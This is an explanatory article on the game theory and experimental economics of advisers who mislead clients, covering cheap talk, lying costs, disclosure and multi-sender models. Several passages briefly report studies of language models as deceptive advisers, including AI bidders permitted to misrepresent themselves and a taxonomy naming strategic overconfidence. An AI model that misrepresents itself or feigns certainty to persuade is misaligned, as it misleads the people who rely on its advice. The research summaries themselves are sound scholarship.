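# Strategic deception by competing advisers

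## What is a contest between advisers, and what counts as deceptive advice?

People making decisions often depend on advisers who know more than they do. Investors listen to analysts, voters listen to candidates, and many people now consult AI models. A contest between advisers occurs when two or more advisers try to influence the same person and at least one of them wants something other than what is best for that person. Economists have studied the theory of self-interested advice since the early 1980s. Psychologists and AI researchers have since studied such contests in experiments, with people or language models as the advisers.

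A small lottery is enough to explain most of the theory. A rack holds ten balls, six white and four black. Two advisers can see the rack, but the client cannot. Each adviser recommends a colour and states how confident she is, the client bets on a colour, and someone then draws a ball at random. Psychologists have run almost exactly this game. In *Blend in or stand out*, participants competed against a rival in advising a client on a raffle of black and white balls, and gave their confidence on a five-star scale.

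In game theory, the *state* is the fact that decides which action is best, which here is the colour of the ball drawn. The advisers know only the odds of each colour, and the client doesn't know even those. An adviser's *message* is what she tells the client, the client's *action* is his bet, and a *payoff* is what either party gains or loses. Game theorists call the adviser the sender and the client the receiver. A client who bets on white wins six times in ten, so an adviser with no interest of her own would just report "white, 60%".

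### What the advisers want

Suppose one adviser earns a commission whenever the client bets on black. Like a seller, she cares what the client does, but not whom he credits with the idea. When the client chooses an amount rather than a colour, theorists measure the conflict by the adviser's *bias*, b, which is the distance between the amount she wants him to choose and the amount that is best for him. If the client would do best to stake 60 dollars and she wants him to stake 80, b is 20.

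If the adviser earns no commission and is instead paid each time the client chooses to follow her over her rival, she no longer cares whether the client bets on black or white. Pundits and political candidates are in roughly this position. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) uses a betting game in which this is the advisers' only motive. The client picks an adviser at the start of each round and bets as that adviser recommends.

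Results differ sharply between the two motives. The seller wants the client to choose black whatever is in the rack, and a client who knows about her commission has good reason to discount anything she says in favour of black. The pundit's incentives depend on her standing with the client. In the game that Kurvers and colleagues analysed, an adviser does best to stay close to the evidence while the client follows her and to lie while he ignores her. A second seller, with a commission on white, might give the client something to check the first one against, whereas a pundit without a rival would have nobody to beat and so no reason to stand out. Applying a finding about one motive to the other therefore requires a separate argument.

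Many advisers have both motives at once. In the experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI bidders compete for a deal with one client, who compares their proposals directly. Each bidder tries to get the client to choose it, and that choice is also the action it recommends. In one version, the instructions permit a bidder to misrepresent its own attributes, costs or capabilities if that helps it win.

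### Ways to mislead a client

An adviser who sees six white balls in the rack and announces "most of the balls are black" is lying. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) makes this exact by treating the accepted meaning of a message as a set of possible states, where the state here is the number of white balls the adviser has seen. The message is a lie if the set excludes the true state, true if the set includes it, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. This definition does not depend on the adviser's motives, though some philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Ordinary usage seems closer to Sobel, who cites a study in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight short stories. Their verdicts depended more on whether the speaker believed the statement than on whether it was false or whether the speaker meant to deceive.

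"Nine of the ten balls are white" is an exaggeration that points the client to the right colour. It is still a lie under the definition above, but a harmless one if the client only has to pick a colour. It can hurt him if he also has to decide how much to stake or compare this adviser with a more careful rival.

An adviser shows false confidence when she overstates her own certainty, for example by declaring "I am certain it will be white" when she is not. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes false claims about the world from false reports of belief and uncertainty. It places strategic overconfidence, where a model appears certain in order to persuade, in the second group. In the ball game, the odds are all that the adviser knows, so if she says 90% when the odds are lower, she misreports both the rack and her own certainty. This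 makes false confidence easier to measure in experiments. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (2017), Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues showed advisers a grid of black and white squares for half a second and asked for advice on a ten-step scale from certainly black to certainly white. They could then measure false confidence as the amount by which the advice was stronger than the evidence.

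Selective omission needs no false statement. Suppose the client knows that there are ten balls and thinks every number of white ones, from none to ten, is equally likely. The adviser truthfully tells him that between one and six are white. If the client takes this at face value, his best estimate is three and a half, and he bets on black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* holds that lies of omission are not lies, since a lie requires a statement. The adviser here does make a statement, but it is true. Sobel calls it true but not the whole truth. The client's bet is the same whether or not we call the advice a lie. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a decision while every disclosed fact remains true. The distinction between lying and omitting does seem to matter to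 advisers. In the *Deceptive Communication* experiment, senders with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lies, and the preference was stronger when the evasion was a partial truth.

All of this concerns what the adviser sends. Whether she *deceives* anyone depends on what the client comes to believe. For Sobel, a message is deceptive if the adviser had another message available that would have left the client closer to the truth. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for the client's beliefs after message $m$. Then $m$ is deceptive in the true state $\theta$ if there is some other message $n$, after which the client gives $\theta$ at least some probability, such that

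$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,\quad \rho(\theta) = 0.$$

The beliefs after $m$ are a weighted average of the beliefs after $n$ and a belief $\rho$ that rules out the truth. For example, if the rack is mostly white and a plain report would have made the client 80% sure of this, but the adviser's message leaves him only 50% sure, the equation holds with $p = 0.625$. The message is therefore deceptive, even if every word of it is true.

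A client who ignores his adviser cannot be deceived in this sense, since no other message would have changed his mind. A lie can also fail to deceive. If every adviser adds three to the number of white balls and the client knows it, he takes "nine" to mean six. Sobel gives sellers' claims and letters of recommendation as examples of this "puffery". *Damage* is different from deception. A message damages the client if another available message would have led him to a better action.

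### The vocabulary of game theory

Theorists usually assume that the client interprets advice by *Bayesian updating*. He multiplies his odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely he would be to hear the message if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, he may start out thinking that a rack is equally likely to be mostly white or mostly black. If the adviser always says "white" when the rack is mostly white, and says it half the time when the rack is mostly black, then hearing "white" moves the client's odds to two to one in favour of a mostly white rack.

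A *best response* is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. For a client who hears "white, 60%" from an honest adviser, the best response is to bet on white. In a *Nash equilibrium*, everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The outcome can still be bad. For example, if an adviser on commission says "black" whatever she sees, and the client ignores her, neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this outcome *babbling*. Its opposite is *full revelation*, in which the client learns the state exactly.

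A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses at random, with probabilities that the player has fixed. If an adviser whom the client is currently ignoring always backed black, her rival could back black with the same confidence, and the client would have no reason to switch. She does better to back black in some rounds and white in others, so that her rival can't predict her advice and match it. The contest is also a *zero-sum game* between the advisers, because the client follows only one of them at a time and each round that one wins, the other loses. The client may win or lose his bet whichever adviser he follows.

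### What the rules let an adviser send

How much truth the client learns depends heavily on whether the adviser can lie, what she loses by lying, and whether she can commit herself in advance. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) studies several of these arrangements in one game. A ball is drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The adviser sees the ball, and the client guesses its colour. He earns two dollars for a correct guess. She earns two dollars whenever he guesses red, so, like a seller, she benefits from one choice whether or not it is right for him.

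Under *cheap talk*, advice costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked by the client before he acts. The adviser would like to say "red" every time. If he does, the word carries no information, and a client who knows the odds guesses blue.

*Verifiable disclosure* forbids false statements but allows silence. An adviser who sees a red ball will show it, so a client who is shown nothing can infer that the ball is blue. In theory, the client always learns the colour, even though the adviser has the same selfish interest as before.

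*Costly misreporting* falls between these two. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost that rises with the size of the lie to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 cheap-talk model. The cost can come from audits, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. Its intensity is set by a number k. When k is zero the model is cheap talk again, and as k grows without limit the adviser comes close to telling the truth. In between, almost every adviser inflates her report and the client discounts it. Advisers keep inflating because the client would discount an honest report too and end up with too low an estimate. The client cannot fully correct for inflation near the top of the scale. If advisers add three to the count in the ten-ball rack, they report racks with seven, eight, nine and ten white balls all as "ten", and the client cannot tell them apart.

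With *commitment*, the adviser chooses and announces a reporting rule before she sees the ball, and cannot depart from it afterwards. Her best rule in the urn game is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A third of all draws are then red balls that she reports as red, and another third are blue balls that she reports as red. A client who hears "red" therefore faces even odds, which is just enough for him to guess red. He learns more than he would if she could lie freely, but less than if she could not lie at all.

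### Measuring who gains

Researchers judge these contests by the client's winnings, how much information gets through, and how often the client follows each adviser. Lizzeri and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the state and the client's action, which is 0 when his guesses are unrelated to the ball and 1 when they always match it. They also separate information sent from information received by calculating what a perfect Bayesian would have done with the same messages. For example, an honest adviser sends a lot of information even when the client ignores it and so receives none.

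It is tempting to treat the three measures as interchangeable. The urn game shows why that fails, even with fully rational players:

| Rule | Correlation between ball and guess | Client guesses correctly | Client guesses red, as the adviser wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 2/3 of the time | never |
| Commitment | 1/2 | 2/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time |
| Verifiable disclosure | 1 | always | 1/3 of the time |

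Under cheap talk, the client always guesses blue and is right two times in three, because two in three balls are blue. Commitment gives him real information to use in his guesses, but only the adviser gains from it. The client now identifies every red ball but mistakes half the blue ones for red, so he is still right two times in three.

Clients can also come to prefer an adviser who doesn't win them more money. Kurvers and colleagues had 802 people act as clients and choose between an honest adviser, who always reported the evidence accurately, and a strategic one, who sometimes lied while the client was ignoring her. The clients tended to drift towards the strategic adviser. They lost nothing by this, because she gave the same advice as the honest adviser once selected, and the experimenters had designed the game so that every way of choosing between the two had the same expected payoff.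 An adviser who kept lying after being selected would have cost the client money.

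## How much truth does a single adviser with a conflicting interest tell?

The simplest case has one adviser, no rival, and a client who knows that she wants him to do more than is good for him. Like the seller with a commission, she cares only about his action. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when such an adviser can say anything without penalty, the client learns roughly where the state lies but never exactly, and the advice becomes less precise as their interests diverge. Much of the later theory starts from this model, and its standard example can be solved by hand.

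### Why honesty unravels

The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The adviser sees it and sends a message, and the client then chooses an action a. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{client}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_{\text{adviser}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2 .$$

The client wants his action to match the state, the adviser wants it to be b higher than the state, and both know b. Because the losses are squared, both mind a large miss far more than a small one.

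Suppose the client believes whatever the adviser reports. In state 0.40 she wants an action of 0.52, so she reports 0.52. If he learns to subtract 0.12, she reports 0.64, and if he learns to subtract 0.24, she reports 0.76. A private code would not help. If every state had its own message and the client decoded each one correctly, the adviser in state 0.40 could send the message for 0.52 and get the action she wants. Full revelation is therefore never an equilibrium when b is above zero, however small.

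Vague messages can be credible even when exact ones can't. If the adviser can only say "low" or "high", she cannot nudge the client's action up by 0.12. She has to choose between two actions that are far apart, and if the state is low enough, "high" would push him well past the action she wants.

To see which vague messages work, divide the scale at the points $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$, and let the adviser report only the interval that contains the state. The client's best action is then the midpoint of that interval. An adviser whose state falls exactly on a boundary has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise advisers just to one side of the boundary would want to send the other message. Her ideal action at the boundary, $t_j + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

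$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right).$$

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b .$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the advice is most precise at the bottom of the scale, where the adviser speaks against her own interest, and vaguest at the top.

This rule also limits how many intervals there can be. If the first has length ℓ, then N of them have a total length of $N\ell + 2bN(N-1)$, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is

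$$N(b) = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four, 0.08 three and 0.12 two. These are the values that Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used to test language models, which revealed far more than the formula allows. Once b reaches 0.25 there is only one interval, so the client learns nothing.

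Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias. Theorists usually focus on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions that this example satisfies, both parties prefer it before the adviser has seen the state. People may therefore settle on it, but the model does not guarantee that they will. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

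### A bias of 0.12

With b = 0.12, there are at most two intervals. They run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, so the upper one is longer by 0.48. The client chooses the midpoint of the interval he is told, which is 0.13 when he hears "low" and 0.63 when he hears "high". At the boundary, the adviser wants 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is halfway between the client's two choices.

In state 0.20 the adviser wants the client to choose 0.32. That is closer to 0.13, his choice after hearing "low", than to 0.63, his choice after hearing "high", so she truthfully says "low". In state 0.30 she wants 0.42 and says "high", and he then chooses 0.21 more than she wants. She would much rather tell him "it is 0.30", but if he believed that, she would also say it in state 0.18, where she wants him to choose 0.30.

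The client's expected loss is the average squared distance between his action and the state. For N intervals it works out as

$$L_{\text{client}} = \frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3} .$$

| Outcome at b = 0.12 | Client's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | 0 | 0.014 |
| Two intervals | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.098 |

Advice limited to two possible messages removes more than half of the loss the client would suffer without advice. The adviser's loss exceeds his by b², or 0.0144, in every row. A client who interprets messages correctly is right on average, so the adviser can't raise his average action. Her evasions only make him less accurate, which hurts her as much as it hurts him. If she could commit to a reporting rule before seeing the state, she would choose complete honesty and cut her loss from 0.050 to 0.014. Once she has seen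 the state, however, a small exaggeration always looks worthwhile. In the urn game of the previous section, the best rule was only half honest because that adviser gained from every guess of "red" and had no interest in accuracy.

The client can also let the adviser decide. She would choose θ + 0.12, and his loss would be 0.014, compared with 0.035 if he listens to her and decides for himself. In this example, letting her decide is better for him whenever cheap talk conveys any information, because with two or more intervals the second term of the loss formula is at least b², which is his entire loss when she decides. Kartik credits Wouter Dessein (2002) with the general result that a client should keep the decision only if the conflict of interest is large enough.

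### Costly lies and credulous clients

In Kartik's model of costly misreporting, bigger lies reduce the adviser's payoff more, which limits how far she exaggerates. Suppose a report m reduces her payoff by $k(m-\theta)^2$ and the scale has no upper or lower limit. If the client expects every report to be too high by x and subtracts x, she gains by exaggerating by more than x when x is below b/k, and by less than x when it is above. In equilibrium, x = b/k. With b = 0.12 and k = 2, she adds 0.06 to every report and he subtracts 0.06, so he learns the state exactly.

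Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani proved in 2007 that on an unbounded scale an adviser can reveal the whole truth, however small the cost of lying, k. On a scale with a top, as in the ten-ball rack, the highest states stay lumped together, and in Kartik's equilibria this group grows as k shrinks. If k is high enough, the adviser conveys some information even at biases above 0.25, where cheap talk would convey none. Kartik also found that unless k is very small, communication can beat handing the adviser the decision, whatever the size of the conflict.

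Credulous clients have a similar effect, even if the adviser has no scruples and faces no audits. If some clients act on her report exactly as stated, too large a lie makes them go further than she wants, so she has a reason to limit the lie. Ottaviani and Squintani modeled a version of this in 2006. Ying Chen added advisers who are honest by nature and also found that strategic advisers inflate their reports.

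The exaggeration hurts only the credulous clients, though. Suppose a fraction q of clients are credulous and the adviser can't tell which ones. On a scale with no ends, the same reasoning as before gives an exaggeration of b/q. If half the clients are credulous and b is 0.12, she adds 0.24 to every report. The wary clients subtract it and learn the state exactly, which is better than anything they could get if everybody were wary. The credulous ones overshoot by 0.24. If only a quarter are credulous, the exaggeration doubles to 0.48 and their loss rises to 0.23, far more than the 0.083 they would lose on the original scale by choosing 0.5 without any advice.

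### How much people lie, and how much gets through

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model has no objection to lying as such. In 2005, Uri Gneezy tested whether real people do by varying how much a lie earned the adviser and cost the client. According to *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013), his subjects deceived mainly when they gained a lot or the other person lost little. They were also less willing to take a selfish gain by lying than to take the same gain without lying (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022, *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*). So people seem to dislike both the harm and the lie itself. A fixed aversion to lying can't explain why the other person's loss mattered, because it would be the same however much that person lost. Battigalli and colleagues suggest guilt, which grows the more the adviser lets the client down.

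Gneezy built his game to measure willingness to lie, and it is less useful for judging how much a wary client can learn. *Lying and Mistrust in the Continuous Deception Game* (Beck, 2020) describes a later version by Erat and Gneezy. The adviser sees the roll of a die and tells the client a number from one to six. The client then picks a number, and both players' payoffs depend on whether it matches the roll. Only the adviser knows the payoffs, so the client cannot tell whether she has a reason to mislead him.

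*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; journal version 2006) reports an experiment in which the client knew the adviser's bias. A computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the adviser. She sent the client a number, and he chose an action from 1 to 9. He earned 110 points for matching the state and fewer the further off he was. She earned most if he chose the state plus her bias, which both saw on their screens. The subjects were mostly UCLA undergraduates, and the software never paired the same two people twice, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

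Full honesty is an equilibrium here at a bias of 0.5. The states are two apart, so claiming the next state up would push the decision further above the adviser's preferred level than honesty leaves it below. At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the adviser's message carries no information. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what people did. Correlations again measure how much information gets through.

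| Bias | What the adviser can reveal in equilibrium | State and message: theory / actual | State and action: theory / actual | Client's average points: theory / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact state | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | "1 or 3" against "5, 7 or 9" | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | "1" against anything higher | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
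| 4 | nothing | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Every correlation falls as the adviser's bias grows, which supports the theory's central idea. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, count this among the established results of 25 years of such experiments. But except at the smallest bias, advisers' messages were more informative than in equilibrium, which economists call *overcommunication*.

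The extra information did the clients surprisingly little good. At a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. The advisers earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in the babbling equilibrium. Cai and Wang calculated that in a 31-round session at this bias, a client who believed every message would have averaged 58.2 points, and one who interpreted the messages in the best possible way would have averaged 76.6. The messages could therefore help a client who knew how to interpret them, but they hurt one who took them literally.

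Of the 580 rounds with a bias of 4, advisers sent "9" in 332, and the state in those rounds averaged 6. They sent "5" in 80 rounds, and in 35 of those the state was 1, presumably because the adviser had added her bias of 4 to the truth. As a result, the state was lower on average when advisers sent "5" than when they sent "3".

### Recommending one of two products

A salesperson usually recommends a product rather than reporting a number, and the customer can always walk out. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, modeled this as a game played by 80 business students at Indiana University. The adviser knows which of two projects, A or B, is worth 10 dollars to the client and which is worth nothing. The client also has an alternative of his own, worth from 0 to 10 dollars, and only he knows its value. If he takes it, the adviser earns nothing.

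A recommendation can be credible here even though the adviser always wants a sale. She gives up the chance to praise project B when she praises project A, and if she earns the same on both, she may as well name the better one. When both projects paid the adviser 8 dollars, advisers named the wrong one only about a tenth of the time, and clients followed 79% of recommendations. Without advice, each project would be worth 5 dollars on average, and a client should choose one of them only half the time.

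This no longer holds when commissions are unequal. In another treatment, A paid the adviser $10 and B paid $5. If clients followed every recommendation, she would always recommend A. Clients who suspect this will accept A less often, and once they accept it half as often as B, she gains nothing by falsely recommending it. With these payoffs and no aversion to lying, clients become that reluctant only when she recommends A in every round, whichever is better. In the experiment, advisers recommended A in 41% of the rounds in which B was better. Clients accepted 45% of recommendations for A and 77% of those for B.

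Equal commissions are not enough to ensure honest advice. Chung and Harbaugh also ran rounds in which half the advisers had the unequal commissions and half earned the same on both projects, and the client could not tell which kind he had. This made any recommendation for A suspect, and the advisers with equal commissions responded by recommending B in 51% of the rounds in which A was better. Clients seem to have missed this, since they accepted 72% of recommendations for B when the actual rate of lying justified only 66%. In a further treatment with equal commissions, B was worth at most 5 dollars to the client, so he leaned towards A from the start. Advisers told him what he was inclined to hear, and wrongly recommended A 62% of the time.

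The earnings roughly match the Crawford–Sobel model's lesson that advisers can gain from being able to commit to telling the truth. Clients made about 27 dollars each over the whole experiment, compared with the 20 they would have made by ignoring all advice. If every adviser had told the truth and every client had acted on it, clients would have made 37.50 dollars and advisers 29.25. Advisers actually made 22.02 dollars, so their freedom to lie cost them about a quarter of what they could have earned.

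The same people went through all the treatments in the same order, so some of the differences may reflect practice. The experiment also had only four observations, because players within a session influence each other and Chung and Harbaugh therefore counted each session as one. The main differences in lying went the predicted way in all four sessions, which is as strong a result as four observations can give.

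### Scruples or limited reasoning?

Advisers reveal more of the truth than they would if they only wanted money. They may dislike lying, in which case Kartik's k measures how much they dislike it. Or they may not think the game through. On this view, called *level-k reasoning*, people differ in how many steps ahead they look, and advice remains informative because many people stop early. The simplest adviser tells the truth and the simplest client believes it. One step up, an adviser assumes that the client will believe her and adds her bias to the truth, while a client assumes that she has done so and subtracts it. A further step up, the adviser always names the highest number and the client ignores her.

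Cai and Wang's data mostly point to limited reasoning. Of the 32 people who played 31 rounds at a bias of 4, only two could be described as truth-tellers as advisers. Eight usually added their bias, ten usually said "9" whatever they saw, and four came close to the most profitable strategy against the clients they actually faced. The other eight followed no clear pattern. Much of the information therefore reached clients through lies. For example, an adviser who adds the bias of 4 and says "5" when the state is 1 is lying, but an alert client can subtract the bias and learn the exact state.

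As further evidence, clients earned less than they could have by ignoring the messages. If advisers disliked lying and clients understood this, the messages would have been more informative, and clients would have earned more by using them than by ignoring them. The losses can't be explained if clients read the messages correctly and acted on them. Carelessness might explain them, since Cai and Wang fitted a model in which people hold correct beliefs but make random errors, and it closely matched the clients' earnings in one session (66.3 points against an actual 65.7). But the model predicted only 23.5 points for the advisers, who actually earned 37.4.

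Cai and Wang also tested whether clients defer to experts, in a session where the adviser's information was reliable only 90% of the time. Overcommunication persisted. I would not give this test much weight, since an adviser who is right 90% of the time is still an expert.

Lafky and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. In their main treatment, 160 students played in teams of two, and teammates had to tell each other what they expected the other side to do and why they favoured a particular message. The adviser team saw a colour, blue or green, and could announce "blue", "green" or "either". The two sides' interests matched when the colour was blue and clashed when it was green. In equilibrium, the messages convey no information and the client averages 50 points. Clients actually averaged 57.6, so there was overcommunication.

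In the written exchanges, about 95% of the advisers' transcripts showed a concern for payoffs, and only 6% showed a wish to be truthful for its own sake. In 85% of cases, the advisers sent the most profitable message given what they said they expected the client to do. Those expectations were often wrong, however, and few advisers expected the client to ignore the message, as he would in equilibrium. Whether the round counted towards the other side's pay made no significant difference, which suggests that kindness played little part.

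This is good evidence that truthful advice can come from calculation, but honesty required little sacrifice in this game. An adviser who saw green and expected to be believed did best by saying "either", which was true and earned her 50 points. Saying "blue" would have earned her 30. People trying to persuade a teammate may also prefer to argue about points rather than principles. The same students later reported the lower of two dice rolls for money, with no other player to deceive. A report of six always paid most, yet 28% of their reports were true. Students who were honest about the dice had also been somewhat more likely to avoid outright lies about the colour, so some aversion to lying does carry over between the tasks, but it predicted little of what people did as advisers.

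A dislike of lying probably matters most when there is little to gain from a lie. In Chung and Harbaugh's game with unequal commissions, advisers earned an average of $4.50 for recommending A (45% of $10) and $3.85 for recommending B. The lie was worth only 65 cents, so even a mild dislike of lying could explain why advisers told it less than half the time. In Cai and Wang's game at a bias of 4, an adviser would have earned 22.8 points by always telling the truth and 50.3 with the most profitable strategy, and hardly anyone was consistently truthful. This pattern fits Gneezy's finding that people lie more readily when they have more to gain.

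The two explanations can work together. Advisers in Beck's investment game overstated the best investment by about 148% on average, while clients suspected an overstatement of only 56%. The advisers seldom told the largest lie available, and they correctly expected clients to be especially suspicious of very large lies. Their restraint was partly tactical, but Beck also found signs that people are more averse to telling bigger lies.

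If limited reasoning is the main cause, advisers should reveal less as they gain experience, whereas a real dislike of lying should last. Cai and Wang saw no clear trend over their 31 rounds, in which people met each partner only once and learned only the results of their own games. In a 2001 experiment, Blume and colleagues let people play 60 rounds, meet the same partners about ten times each and see a summary of how other pairs had fared. Over time, the advisers revealed less and the clients became harder to fool.

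## In theory, does a second adviser bring out the truth?

A client who can't trust one biased adviser might ask another. Courts do this when they hear both sides of a case. As Gentzkow and Kamenica note in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), the belief that competition brings out information also underlies free speech protections and media ownership rules. Assume for now that both advisers are like sellers on commission, and that the client reasons correctly about what they tell him. How much the second adviser helps then depends largely on whether the advisers can lie and how their interests differ.

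### Advisers who can hide evidence but not fake it

Suppose the client wants to know how many of the ten balls in the rack are white, and every number from none to ten is equally likely. The advisers can withhold information but can't say anything false. If four balls are white, an adviser who wants him to overestimate can say "at least four". A client who takes this at face value estimates seven, the average of the numbers from four to ten. A client who reasons correctly notices that she didn't say "at least five" and learns from her alone that exactly four are white, as with verifiable disclosure in the urn game.

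If a second adviser wants the client to underestimate, her best truthful statement is "at most four". Even the credulous client can combine this with the first adviser's "at least four" and conclude that the answer is exactly four. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied this kind of contest in general in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the client is sophisticated and knows enough about the issue and the advisers' preferences. For other clients, competition is not generally enough to bring out the truth, but it can be when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. If both advisers in the example wanted an overestimate, both would say "at least four", and the credulous client would still estimate seven.

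In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the requirement is that in each state, some adviser wants that state known. Two directly opposed advisers meet it because any wrong estimate is either too high or too low, and one of them gains by correcting it.

A rival with opposing interests is especially useful to a client who is unsure what his adviser wants. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) modelled a seller who may gain or lose from a sale and a buyer who doesn't know which. If she shows him nothing, he can no longer infer the worst, because she may be hiding bad news about a product she wants to sell or good news about one she would rather keep.

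The advisers in these examples already have the evidence. If they have to find it, each may leave the work to the others. Onuchic cites a 2017 result by Kartik, Lee and Suen that, for this reason, a client may prefer consulting one biased expert to consulting two with opposite biases.

### Asking two advisers who can lie

Under cheap talk, neither adviser can prove anything. In the model from the previous section, with a state between 0 and 1 and squared losses, the client now has two advisers who both know the state. The high adviser wants the client's action to be 0.1 above the state, and the low adviser wants it 0.1 below.

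Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, modelled a client who consults two biased experts in turn, with the second hearing the first's advice. The client cannot always learn the exact state. Consulting both experts rather than one always helps him if their biases are opposed, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

A second opinion from a like-minded adviser is worth very little. Suppose the state is 0.5, both advisers want the client to choose an action 0.1 above it, and the first adviser says 0.6. The second also wants the client to choose 0.6, so she confirms it.

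The low adviser, by contrast, has a reason to object when the high adviser exaggerates. But near the bottom of the scale, she can't always do so credibly. Suppose the client learned every state exactly. In state 0.10, the low adviser would like an action of 0. She would use any reply to the high adviser's "0.10" that brought the action below 0.10, so no such reply can exist. In state 0.05, however, the high adviser wants an action of 0.15 and can claim that the state is 0.10, because the low adviser has no reply that would bring the action back down.

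Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can sometimes restore full revelation. With the same numbers, a rebuttal might help as follows. The high adviser says 0.10, the low adviser objects that the state is 0.05, and the high adviser then concedes or insists. The client acts at 0.05 if the high adviser concedes and at 0.25 if she insists. In state 0.05 the high adviser wants 0.15, so both outcomes miss by 0.10 and she loses nothing by conceding. In state 0.10 she wants 0.20, so insisting is better for her. The low adviser therefore gets the lower action only if the objection is true, and a false objection leaves him worse off than if he had not objected.

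This works only if the client is willing to act at 0.25 when neither adviser has named a number above 0.10. The same problem arises when the advisers report at the same time.

### What to do when the reports disagree

When two advisers report simultaneously, neither can adjust her story to what the other has said. If both are biased upwards, the client can act on the lower report. Neither adviser can then raise his action by exaggerating alone, so both may as well tell the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) showed that full revelation is always possible when the biases point in the same direction, however large, in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*.

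Getting the truth is harder when the advisers have opposed biases. Suppose the client expects the truth from both, but the high adviser reports 0.6 and the low adviser reports 0.5. One of them has lied, and the client doesn't know which. To keep both honest, he needs a response that would leave neither adviser better off for having lied. If the liar had told the truth, she would have ended up 0.10 away from the action she wanted, so his response must leave her at least that far away.

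| Client's action | Distance from what the high adviser wants, if she lied (state 0.5, she wants 0.6) | Distance from what the low adviser wants, if she lied (state 0.6, she wants 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Splitting the difference rewards whichever adviser lied, and believing one of them rewards that adviser if she is the liar. An action of 0.7 rewards neither. In general, if the high adviser reports h, the low adviser reports l, and each has a bias of size b, the condition that Ambrus and Takahashi derived becomes

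$$a \notin (l,\; l+2b) \;\cup\; (h-2b,\; h).$$

Here the client must stay out of the ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.6, so he has to act at 0.7 or above, or at 0.4 or below.

Larger biases widen these ranges until no action deters both advisers from lying. With biases of +0.3 and −0.3 and reports of 0.55 and 0.45, every action between 0 and 1 would reward at least one adviser for lying. For opposed advisers on this scale, full revelation is possible only if the sizes of the two biases total at most 0.5.

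Even with small biases, it is hard to see why the client would act at 0.7. He always does what is best given his beliefs, so he would have to believe that the state is about 0.7. That would mean both advisers had understated it, even the high adviser, who wants him to aim high. The theory allows this because the usual definition of equilibrium hardly restricts what people believe after an event that should never happen in equilibrium.

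Battaglini (1999), in an early version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested such beliefs by giving each adviser a small chance, ε, of mistakenly observing a random state. The advisers can then disagree even if neither is lying. The chance that both are mistaken is only ε², so one of them is almost certainly right and the state is either 0.5 or 0.6. If the two are equally likely, the client's best action is 0.55, which is the response that rewards lying. Battaglini concluded that when the state is a single number, no plausible equilibrium reveals it fully.

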